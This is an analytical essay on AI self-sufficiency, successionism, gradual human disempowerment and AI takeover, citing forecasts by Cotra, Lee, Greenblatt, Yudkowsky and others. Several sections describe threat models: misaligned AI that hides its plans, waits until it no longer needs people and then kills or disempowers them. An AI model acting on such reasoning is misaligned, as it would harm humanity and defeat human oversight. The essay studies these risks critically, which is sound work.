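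The definition depends on what machines do as well as what they could do. If AI could run power stations but people still ran them all, the machines might lose power before they could build the robots they needed. Cotra expects only a short gap between AI being able to do a job and AI doing it, because companies would race to automate any work that AI could do more cheaply. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

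The machines would first need electricity. Robots would have to maintain the power stations, transmission lines and data centres. Chips also wear out, so the machines would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers and make the equipment that does the etching. They would have to build and repair the robots too. Over longer periods, they would need to plan ahead to replace mines that ran out, cope with their own pollution and protect the grid from solar storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science well beyond what humans have achieved.

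Machines that could do only part of this would have a period of grace, as human survivors would with stored food. Suppose robots could keep the power on but could not make chips, and 5 per cent of the chips failed each year. After t years the share still working would be

0.95^t

That leaves about 8 per cent after 50 years and 0.6 per cent after 100. The machines would last only if they learned to make chips in that time. Machines that could do everything except make chips could therefore decline slowly, with some chance of recovery, while machines that could not supply enough electricity would stop within days.

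### What would stop first

If everyone vanished today, electricity would fail first. A grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. When demand is too high, the generators slow down, the frequency drops, and equipment disconnects itself to avoid damage. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, against a normal 60, before operators could cut off enough customers (Crump, 2022, *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?*). With everyone gone, there would be no operators to stop similar imbalances from spreading.

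*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* estimates how long North American power stations would run unattended. An engineer who writes for the newspaper column The Straight Dope as SDStaff Una based the estimates on experience in control rooms and on asking other operators.

| Power station | Time it might run unattended | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours in many cases | Empty coal bunkers and unanswered alarms |
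| Natural gas | 1 to 3 days | Falling pressure in the pipelines |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A step that requires an operator |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |

The failure of one power station can also shut down others. In the North American blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants shut down within a few hours, even though operators were trying to save the grid. SDStaff Una guesses that without humans, most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours, apart from a few places near dams, and hardly any sites would still have power after a week. The estimate is informal and dates from when coal supplied half of American electricity. Coal now supplies far less, but much of it has been replaced by gas, which depends on pipelines that would fail within days.

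Most data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, would then switch to diesel generators, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). The institute's standard requires only 12 hours of fuel, according to the trade magazine Mission Critical. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) reports that emergency generators fail 40 per cent of the time and that most would run for at most one or two days without an attendant. A site with its own solar panels, batteries and automatic controls might have power for weeks or even years, but an AI system there would have no robot able to replace a broken cooling pump.

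### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years, and could do so within five. In 2026 she debated this with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported on robots and self-driving cars for years. Lee thinks the chance of it happening within 20 years is less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they agree on much of what machines would need, but not on how hard it would be to get.

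Lee's main argument is that physical technology spreads more slowly than people expect. Six years before the debate, he saw small robots delivering lunches on a university campus and wrote that they would soon be everywhere. They worked well and needed no breakthrough, but they are still uncommon, perhaps because of repair costs and thin profits. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of situations correctly a decade ago, but the company is still expanding city by city. Lee expects that once a humanoid robot has every necessary human ability, it will take another 10 to 20 years to reach the hundred million or billion robots that would replace human workers.

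These comparisons are good evidence about the years before extinction, when people buy a robot only if it costs less than a human worker. After extinction there would be no human workers to hire instead, and machines could use robots that no business would have bought. But they would have to start with whatever people had already found worth building, so Lee's point about cost still matters.

The two also disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them, in which case better AI would make existing robot bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also poor compared with human ones. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. He accepts that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if engineers redesigned the world's machines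 with bigger knobs.

Another dispute concerns *tacit knowledge*, the skills that workers have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI systems on this knowledge, since chip factories already struggle to meet demand. She also expects future systems to learn an unfamiliar job by reading about it, trying it badly and improving.

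Cotra's reply is more convincing for chip factories, where there is a great deal of money to be made, than for the mines, railways and chemical plants that supply them. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, asked who would bother to automate thousands of obscure parts of the economy, and Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do it. Lee expects firms to use cheaper specialised machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job, and to hire a person for the rest. If he is right, an almost entirely automatic economy could still stop without people, because somebody would have to be at the mine in Chile when the machine there jammed.

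Cotra mentions that very capable AI systems might avoid most of these problems by directing laboratory work towards tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves and build what they need from common elements. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it might take decades to develop. Nobody has built such machines, so there is no trend to forecast from.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also covers AI risk, Cotra traces such disagreements to different readings of history. People who expect slow change point out that the richest economies kept growing at about 2 per cent a year for more than a century, even as electricity, television and computers arrived. Those who expect fast change look back 10,000 years and see growth accelerating, because more people produced more ideas and better ideas fed more people. If machines could do everything needed to make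 more machines, the same feedback might return and run much faster. Each side also has an explanation of why the other is wrong, which makes both hard to persuade.

### Robots and researchers

The evidence on robots is mixed. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend, because most buyers wanted them for research or publicity and few of the robots could do much useful work. Factories also made about 570,000 robotic arms, an older technology whose output doubles only every eight years.

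The scarcest parts of humanoid robots are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If useful robots caused a surge in demand at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume people run the factories, so robots that helped build other robots could eventually raise output faster.

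The number of robots in service depends on how long they last as well as on how many factories make:

robots in service = yearly output × average working life in years

Factories making 10 million robots a year could keep only about 190,000 in service if each robot lasted a week, but 100 million if each lasted ten years. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which these factories could supply even if each robot lasted only a year. Reaching Lee's figure of a hundred million or more would require robots about as durable as a car.

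Machines would also have to replace the people who do intellectual work. In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra describes three stages of automation. At *adequacy*, machines can make at least some progress in an industry with no people in it. At *parity*, removing the machines would slow the industry more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, people only hinder the machines, as they do now in computer chess. Farming has not reached adequacy, because tractors cannot produce crops without farmers.

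She thinks that AI research hasn't reached adequacy either, though it may be close. If AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, replaced every human researcher, she would expect progress to stop within weeks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* helps explain why. AI systems can complete enormous software projects when a test shows whether each attempt worked, because they can keep trying. On many other tasks they show poor judgement and struggle to notice their mistakes.

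The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that AI agents could not yet operate independently for as long as a loss of human control would probably require. They lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves. Findings like these date quickly because, according to the report, the length of tasks agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

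*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) questions whether a machine could sustain its own improvement. Scientists have made many of the components of a living cell, but to make life they would need all the processes that produce and maintain those components to work together without disabling one another. A machine that sustained its own improvement would face a similar problem, and the essay predicts that major new ideas in AI will come from humans for the foreseeable future.

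The comparison with life applies even better to a whole machine economy, which could fail if it lacked a single lubricant. But self-sufficient machines would not need to improve themselves at first, because they could copy existing designs for decades before a shortage forced them to invent something. Physical testing may therefore limit them more than original research does. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how systems such as self-driving cars must encounter failures in the real world before they can learn from them, and how few people want to be exposed to those failures.

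Cotra says she would track how fast robotic hands improve and how fast factories produce humanoid robots. Lee will watch how many robots there are and what they can do, but above all how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. Cotra also wants someone to count how many people today's AI population depends on. She guesses tens of millions, and Lee agrees. A fall in that number towards zero would be a clearer sign that the threshold is approaching than any test of intelligence.

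### Extinction before and after the threshold

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the RAND study of AI and extinction, lists four things an AI system would need in order to kill everyone. It would need extinction as a goal, control of the physical systems that could cause it, and the ability to persuade people to help while hiding the plan. It would also have to keep working without people, because society would collapse before everyone was dead and the system would still have to reach the survivors.

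An AI system without this last ability would be much more dangerous to civilisation than to the species. If it released a pathogen that killed most people, the power would fail soon after the engineers stopped coming to work. The machines would shut down while islanders and remote villagers were still alive.

Some weapons would go on killing after the machines had stopped. Vermeer describes industrial greenhouse gases that are far stronger than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes could make all of Earth uninhabitable. Mirror bacteria might also spread without help if they behaved as scientists fear. An AI system that used either could end both the civilisation and the species without being self-sufficient. However, making that much gas would take a large industry, which people would have a chance to notice.

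Cotra argues that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before they killed the last human, or they would destroy themselves too. This gives a system that plans well and wants to survive a good reason to wait. That reason wouldn't restrain a system that put no value on its own survival, or one that obeyed a person who wanted everyone dead. A system could also wrongly conclude that it no longer needed people. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few people still working are essential. An AI system that attacked humans during that period might not discover that it lacked a skill it needed until it had killed the last person who had it.

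The threshold changes the second of the two coupling figures, the chance that civilisation ends if the species does. Let s be the chance that machines are self-sufficient when humans die out, and w the chance that such machines survive whatever killed the humans. Then

P(civilisation ends | species ends) = 1 − s × w

The table applies this to an extinction in 2036. For the plague and the asteroid, s is set at either 50 per cent, which is close to Cotra's forecast, or 5 per cent, which is consistent with Lee's. The other figures are invented.

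| Cause of human extinction in 2036 | s | w | Chance that civilisation ends too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only plague, Cotra's forecast | 50% | 90% | 55% |
| Human-only plague, Lee's forecast | 5% | 90% | 95.5% |
| Giant asteroid, Cotra's forecast | 50% | 10% | 95% |
| AI that waited until it was ready | 95% | 95% | about 10% |

Whether machines could keep a civilisation running depends as much on what kills the humans as on when the machines become self-sufficient. A plague would leave the machinery intact, while an asteroid large enough to kill everyone would probably wreck it. A capable AI system with the goal of surviving would attack only once it could do without humans, so even someone who shares Lee's doubts about dates should expect civilisation to outlast an extinction it caused.

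If the machines stopped, the surviving animals might eventually evolve into another technological species. A lasting machine society could prevent that, even without hostility, by using the land and heating the planet. People now use about 20 terawatts of energy, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines used about 500 times as much energy as people do now, supplied by nuclear power, the heat alone would warm the planet by roughly 5 or 6 °C. But to block a species that takes 100 million years to evolve, the machines would have to last that long or do permanent damage first.

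### Whether the machines would continue our civilisation

A machine society that could run power stations might still not be our civilisation in any sense that matters. It helps to ask separately whether the society functions, what it inherits from us, whether anyone in it is conscious, and what it values.

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known description of a society that passes the first two tests but fails the third. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he imagines an economy more complex and inventive than any today, in which no being is conscious or has welfare that matters morally. He calls it "a Disneyland without children". Competition could bring this about if conscious thought used more time or energy than a simpler process that could replace it, because agents that gave it up would outcompete the rest.

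Bostrom's mechanism works only if a system can be intelligent without being conscious. Many philosophers think that any system that processes information in the right way is conscious, whatever it is made of, and perhaps a system must process information that way to plan and learn as flexibly as a person. No accepted test could settle whether the machines were conscious, and no humans would be left to apply one.

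| Machine society | Works without humans? | Inherits from us? | Conscious? | Shares our values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heirs who keep up our science, art and laws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Bostrom's empty economy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Happy machines with no interest in art or justice | Yes | Mainly technology | Yes | Few |
| A solar-powered library that nobody uses | For a while | Yes | No | No |

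The first three are continuations, because agents keep human knowledge or technology in use. The library is only an archive. Bostrom's empty economy counts as a continuation because the definition of a civilisation doesn't require its agents to feel anything. Whether that continuation is worth having is a separate question. Greaves would probably call the empty economy an existential catastrophe, and Torres would call it normative extinction.

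What machines inherit from us would also change with time. Today's AI systems learn largely from human writing, so the first machine society would start with more of our knowledge than any earlier society inherited from its predecessors. Cotra expects its technology to become unrecognisable, and perhaps to end up as microscopic machines that reproduce like bacteria. That alone wouldn't break the line of descent, since our civilisation descends partly from Babylon's even though a Babylonian wouldn't recognise a smartphone. Institutions such as marriage, pensions and hospitals seem less likely to last, because they exist for humans, who have families, grow old and fall ill.

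Values are the part of our civilisation that machines are least certain to inherit. A system trained on our books can describe kindness accurately without being kind. It might also preserve our mathematics but be conscious and miserable, in which case it would continue our civilisation while making the world worse.

### The dispute over succession

Most public arguments about extinction by AI concern what will happen. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They found that speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the risk is manageable, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks control is impossible in the long run, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. *Successionists* reject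 or qualify that premise because they think it could be good, or acceptable, for machines to take our place.

In *Mind Children* (1988) and later work, the roboticist Hans Moravec described future robots as humanity's offspring, who would carry on what we had begun and whom we should help before stepping aside. People already accept that their children will replace them, and most of what they hope to pass on is culture, which a machine can learn.

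The best reply to Moravec is that one generation usually replaces another without ending the family. Human children could still be born alongside the machines, so the comparison supports making room for new descendants but not ending the old line. Moravec could answer that he meant a peaceful retirement, but then his argument applies only to machines that would let us retire.

Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that we should engineer our own extinction and leave the planet to artificial beings. He claims that we would have a strong moral reason to make the world much better for future generations if we could do so at a comparatively small sacrifice to ourselves. Artificial beings could be designed to have better lives than ours, he argues, but they would need the resources that future humans would otherwise use.

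Shiller's argument assumes that there are not enough resources for both humans and machines, which is doubtful if machines can live in space. It also requires great confidence that the machines would be conscious. If the chance were 10 per cent, their lives would need to contain more than ten times as much value as the human lives they replaced for the exchange to be a gain on average. Waiting for better evidence would do little harm compared with a mistake that nobody could reverse. Shiller's defenders can reply that these are reasons to delay, and that his conclusion would still follow if resources were limited and we became confident that the machines were conscious.

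Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and reward), argues that AI will inevitably succeed humanity. He reasons that no single authority speaks for humanity, and that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and will not stop at the human level. The most intelligent agents will then tend to gain resources and power. He adds that we may choose to see the machines as our offspring and take pride in them.

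Even if Sutton is right, something isn't good just because it will happen, and people try to postpone death although they can't avoid it. His first premise is also weaker than it looks, because governments agreed, without a world authority, to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But those chemicals had substitutes, whereas AI gives its owners commercial and military advantages. The Carnegie Endowment's contrast between mirror life and nuclear weapons supports Sutton on this point.

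Another argument is that favouring humans over machines is a form of prejudice. In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of machines. If it is wrong to discount someone's interests because of their race, the reasoning goes, it is also wrong to discount them because of the material they are made of. This is a strong objection to mistreating conscious machines, but it gives no reason for humans to disappear, because taking another group's interests seriously doesn't require giving up your own.

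Among the critics, Torres focuses on the people who would have to die. On Torres's equivalence view, no later achievement by machines could make up for killing them. Successionists can answer that this view has no objection if people freely stop having children. But a real handover, carried out by a few companies within a few decades, would not be voluntary, because eight billion people have not agreed to it.

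Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that successionist ideas are likely to spread because they comfort people. People find it painful to watch AI advance while recognising its dangers, and an ideology can ease that pain by presenting replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Cultural evolution will select the versions that do this best. Anyone who finds such a view comforting therefore has a reason to check it more carefully.

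This explains why people might believe in succession whether or not it is right, but it can't show that they are wrong. A successionist could say the same about attachment to our own species, since natural selection would have produced that attachment whether or not humans deserved it. Both sides need arguments that don't depend on how their beliefs arose.

Some successionists defend a milder view. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* agrees that it would be foolish to fill the universe with whatever maximises a formula for value, but points out that succession could instead mean replacing each person with a copy of an AI model that people admire. The commenter would be delighted to see an improved kind of forest somewhere, but would not replace every forest on Earth with it, because variety has value too. The same reasoning supports creating admirable machines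 while keeping humans.

### AI and the empty sky

If machines often outlived their makers, astronomers might expect to see signs of them. The economist Robin Hanson argued in the 1990s that the silence is evidence of a *Great Filter*, something that almost always stops dead matter from becoming life that spreads visibly through space. If N is the number of suitable planets and p the chance that any one of them produces such life, then

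expected number of visible civilisations = N × p

The galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets, but we see no civilisation beyond our own, so the chance that a suitable planet produces a visible civilisation is probably no more than about 1 in 10 billion. Whatever keeps that chance so low, known as the Great Filter, could lie behind us, for example in the origin of life, or ahead of us, in something that destroys civilisations at about our stage. AI seems an obvious candidate for a filter ahead of us.

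Extinction by machines is a poor explanation for why we see no other civilisations if the machines survive. Machines that killed their makers and then spread through space would be as visible as the makers would have been, and might spread faster because they could tolerate long journeys. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) makes a related argument about probes that copy themselves from the materials they find. Once a civilisation has launched such probes, they can keep spreading whatever happens at home, so a filter that strikes after the launch cannot explain why we see nothing.

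The absence of any sign of alien machines is stronger evidence against slow expansion than against very fast expansion. Machines that set out from 100 million light years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light would arrive about 101 million years later, only a million years after the first light from their departure. Most observers would see no sign of the machines until shortly before they arrived.

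Machines that failed soon after killing their makers would better explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, since neither would be left to travel or send signals. This would happen if AI systems usually destroyed their civilisations before the systems could run mines and chip factories without help. But it would have to happen almost everywhere. If 1,000 civilisations in the galaxy had reached our stage, each would need less than about a 1 in 1,400 chance of escaping for all of them to be more likely than not to have failed.

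It is hard to see why AI would be that consistent. Systems that planned well would wait until they could survive alone, and some would make the attempt too late or never make it. Others might survive and stay quietly on their own planets, but that would leave the sky empty only if every one of them stayed there for millions of years.

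## Humans alive in a civilisation that machines run

People could lose control of their civilisation and still be alive. Power stations, laboratories and hospitals would keep working, perhaps better than they do now, but machines would make the important decisions and no human could overrule them. This would be neither extinction nor collapse, since the species would survive and its technology would keep advancing. Whether the civilisation would still have ended depends on how essential human direction is to a civilisation.

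### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

People in the AI industry often give a single figure, "p(doom)", for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some mean literal extinction while others also include the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no scientific way to work out the odds.

In the October preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish permanent human disempowerment from human extinction and irreversible civilisational collapse. Disempowered people may be numerous and prosperous, but they have lost all meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and every realistic way of regaining it.

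These outcomes can overlap, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. Disempowerment might not involve a disaster at all, so the preprint splits the total risk into two parts:

P(permanent ending) = P(permanent ending and catastrophe) + P(permanent ending and no catastrophe)

Anyone who considers only wars, plagues and sabotage assumes that the last term is zero. Sienicki and Sienicki give no number for either term and say that they do not estimate a probability of extinction. Their work therefore helps readers sort claims about AI, but not decide how worried to be.

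Handing decisions to machines is not disempowerment under their definition as long as people can take the decisions back. For example, a city that lets software control its traffic lights has delegated a task, but the council can still replace the software.

### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control through ordinary choices by companies, governments and consumers, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and boycott, but more because these systems cannot work without people. Employers need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent.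 Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Ideas need people to spread them, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

If machines could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, institutions would depend less on people. A company that insisted on human approval for every purchase would lose business to faster rivals. A government that relied on human analysts and soldiers might fall behind its neighbours. Young people would have less reason to train for jobs that machines would soon do. Influence in one area would also bring influence in others. For example, a company that profited from automation could pay for lobbying and advertising that made further automation easier.

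A state that gets most of its money by taxing wages needs people who are healthy and educated enough to earn well, which gives even a selfish ruler a reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later.

Suppose that machines take over most of the work and the state taxes their owners' profits instead of wages. In this invented example, the state raises 100 units a year and could save 4 by closing schools and clinics. The closures would eventually reduce wages by a tenth.

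| | State that taxes wages | State that taxes machine profits |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages | 80 | 5 |
| Revenue from machine profits | 20 | 95 |
| Saved by closing schools and clinics | 4 | 4 |
| Tax lost when wages fall by a tenth | 8 | 0.5 |
| Net effect on the budget | −4 | +3.5 |

The first government loses money if it neglects its people, while the second saves money. The second might still keep schools open out of conviction or because voters insisted, but it would no longer have a financial reason to.

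Voters would lose other kinds of leverage too. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats its army risks a coup. Automated forces might obey every order, and automated surveillance could identify the organisers of a protest before it began. Elections might continue, but ministers would increasingly rely on AI systems to interpret the law and to recommend and draft new laws.

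Countries that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call *rentier states*, provide some evidence of what happens when a state needs its people less. Their rulers depend less on taxpayers and can use oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained a firm one through decades of large oil revenues, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the pressures that created them. But Norway still needs human workers, soldiers and officials, so it cannot show what would happen if a state needed none of them.

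### Whether people could keep control or take it back

Elected governments could try to prevent this by taxing the profits of automation and paying everyone an income, requiring human approval for important decisions, and forbidding AI systems to own property. People can stop working without losing political influence. Pensioners, for example, vote in large numbers, and governments are reluctant to cut their pensions.

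Kulveit and colleagues support several of these measures but expect most limits on AI to buy time rather than solve the problem. If the state paid everyone's income, people would depend on the government they once funded, and it would gain economic power over them. Pensioners also depend on the state, but they have working relatives, and human officials and judges uphold their rights. A country that kept people in charge might become poorer and weaker than one that didn't, so the limits would probably have to be international. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

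Owning the machines might not be enough for people to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats mostly remained rich, though, so the example shows only that owners can lose influence.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that these scenarios leave out resistance. In the accounts he criticises, every feedback makes matters worse, as though people would do nothing about their own decline. He argues that people act on what they believe about a technology, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause the withdrawals that ruin it. Fear of losing control could lead to protests, bans and new political movements long before machines could run a state. However, he thinks that advanced AI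 and people's reactions to its expected arrival could each cause serious disruption.

His objection is convincing for the early stages, when people still have something to withhold. A general strike can stop an economy only if that economy needs workers. Resistance would therefore be most likely to work while the danger still looked remote, but it would also be hardest to organise then.

Delegation can also be reversed in principle. Sienicki and Sienicki think people keep meaningful control if they have real decision rights, a replacement for the AI system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A legal right to switch the system off might not be enough. If nobody remembered how to run the tax office, or if a shutdown would stop food deliveries, parliament could vote to take back control and be unable to go through with it. Governments could check for this by occasionally running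 essential services without AI.

### A sudden takeover with survivors

Under gradual disempowerment, people would have years to object. In a takeover, AI systems would seize power against their developers' wishes, perhaps very quickly. Whether anyone survived would depend on the systems' goals and how they had taken power.

Ryan Greenblatt offers rough numbers in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AI systems took effectively all power, he guesses that there would be a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within 300 years. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average, so the expected share of people killed is

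0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) estimated the risks from sets of comparable events and also found that the expected degree of AI control over the world was far greater than the chance of human extinction. Freitas-Groff also describes his exercise as rough.

The main reason to expect survivors is that sparing people would cost very little. Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's light. If R is Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, that share is

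πR² / 4πd² ≈ 1 / 2.2 billion

Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the machines' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Machines that cared even very slightly about humans might therefore keep them alive. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, notes that people willingly use far more than a trillionth of their resources on things they barely care about, such as respecting gods they don't believe in. The machines might also spare us because they would get something in return from others who valued human survival, such as aliens they met later.

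Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a superintelligence would not leave Earth its sunlight just because it would lose little by doing so. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault would not give away $77 just because he could afford it.

Yudkowsky also doubts that humans could earn enough to live on. Comparative advantage means that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that it does not guarantee a living wage. Suppose a person's daily work is worth one meal to the machines, while the land that feeds that person could earn the machines the equivalent of 50 meals a day as a solar farm. The machines would gain by hiring the worker, but they would gain much more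 by taking the land. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but most horses' work was no longer worth the price of their feed.

Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* gives further reasons for machines to kill people. One is that plants and animals contain energy a machine could use. By his unchecked figure, burning everything alive on a square metre of land would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight there, which seems a small gain. He also argues that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, so killing them would be safer than watching them for ever. A commenter on the essay replies that even several AI guards for every human would use only a tiny share of the machines' resources.

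Christiano finds a war between several AI systems a more plausible danger. A system that paused to protect people might lose the war, whereas the delay would hardly matter to a system without rivals. He puts the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at around 50 per cent, not 99 per cent.

Most of the disagreement comes down to whether AI systems would care about humans at all. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a weak concern at 85 per cent, and the chance that a weak concern would be enough to protect people from industrial expansion at about 80 per cent. Together these give

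0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

One reader of his notes put the chance of even weak concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using 15 per cent instead of 85 lowers the result from 68 to 12 per cent. Neither figure rests on data, because nobody has observed an AI system with that much power.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on AI and extinction, argues that a system that behaves kindly 95 per cent of the time need not be 95 per cent kind. Soares adds that a system with some fondness for humans might replace us with an improved imitation, just as people who protect wild places often reshape them to their own taste. His point weakens the comparison with human kindness, but it doesn't show that AIs are unlikely to care sincerely about existing people.

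In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either fairly few deaths or extinction, with little in between. He argues that people would fight back instead of letting factories slowly crowd them out. If he is right, the machines would have less opportunity to kill most people through neglect, and more reason either to reach an agreement with people or to kill them all.

Survival might also amount to very little. Greenblatt notes that a weak concern for humans might not protect the rest of the planet. The machines could boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter, or scan human brains and run them as software.

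### Has the civilisation ended?

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between *relative disempowerment*, in which people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence, and *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs. It is harder to tell whether a civilisation has ended in the relative case, because nothing obvious has gone wrong.

One answer is that the civilisation continues when machines take charge. Its knowledge is still in use, its power stations still run, and the word "civilisation" doesn't imply that humans are in control. When the Manchus conquered China in the seventeenth century, Chinese civilisation carried on with the same script and much the same civil service examinations. Most people have never directed their civilisation anyway. Medieval Europe was a civilisation even though its peasants had no vote and no say in their kings' wars.

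The opposing answer is that human civilisation ends when people can no longer shape it. Lords needed the peasants' grain, and peasants could hide it, run away or revolt. The Manchus governed China largely through Chinese officials. Humans held all the power in both societies, although it was shared very unequally. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people under machine rule might resemble cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence. On this view, the civilisation would not be theirs, just as ours does not belong to the cattle living in it.

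Both answers seem right to me, because a civilisation would continue, with most of what it had inherited from us, but it would no longer be a human civilisation in the sense that people value. The change might also have no clear date. Parliament could meet every week throughout it, and historians might never agree on the last year in which a vote made a difference. Whether people should welcome machine rulers is part of the wider dispute about succession.

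Peoples who survived conquest but lost self-government show what relative disempowerment can be like. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Modern tools and digital media have helped their artists make more elaborate traditional work and reach more people, yet their cultures have little influence over the states around them. These peoples survived losing control of their land and laws, but for generations outsiders made many of the decisions that shaped their lives, including how to school their children.

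Some conquered peoples have recovered part of what they lost. Greenland gained home rule in 1979 and wider self-government in 2009, after more than two centuries of colonial rule. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition requires the loss of control to be permanent, but people ruled by machines could not know whether their loss was permanent or would only last a very long time.

Gradual disempowerment might not bring the mass death from violence and disease that colonial conquest did. But colonial rulers needed food, water and breathable air, as their subjects did, and often needed their subjects' labour too. Machines might need none of these. Campaigners could also sometimes appeal to colonial rulers' consciences or to voters at home, whereas under machine rule there might be no wider human public to appeal to.

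### How lost influence could become extinction

Losing influence would endanger people indirectly, by leaving them unable to stop things that could kill them. Kulveit and colleagues describe how machines might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and how the economy might stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI replaces human workers until people cannot afford what they need to survive.

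This could happen in an economy that was growing quickly. Suppose that people spend 10 per cent of their income on food, their incomes rise by 2 per cent a year, and competition for land raises food prices by 5 per cent a year. To buy the same food after t years, they need this share of their income:

10% × (1.05 / 1.02)^t

The share reaches 100 per cent after about 79 years, even though incomes have risen almost fivefold. Entertainment and medical advice might be nearly free by then, but they can't replace food.

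High prices alone would not end the species, because a family that grows its own food on its own land does not need a wage. For extinction, the machines would also have to take that land or make it uninhabitable. Property rights would protect such families only while somebody enforced them, and people without influence over courts or police could not ensure that. Even if nobody took the land, pollution or waste heat from a vast industry could ruin it. Losing property rights or a habitable environment is therefore a better warning of extinction than losing jobs.

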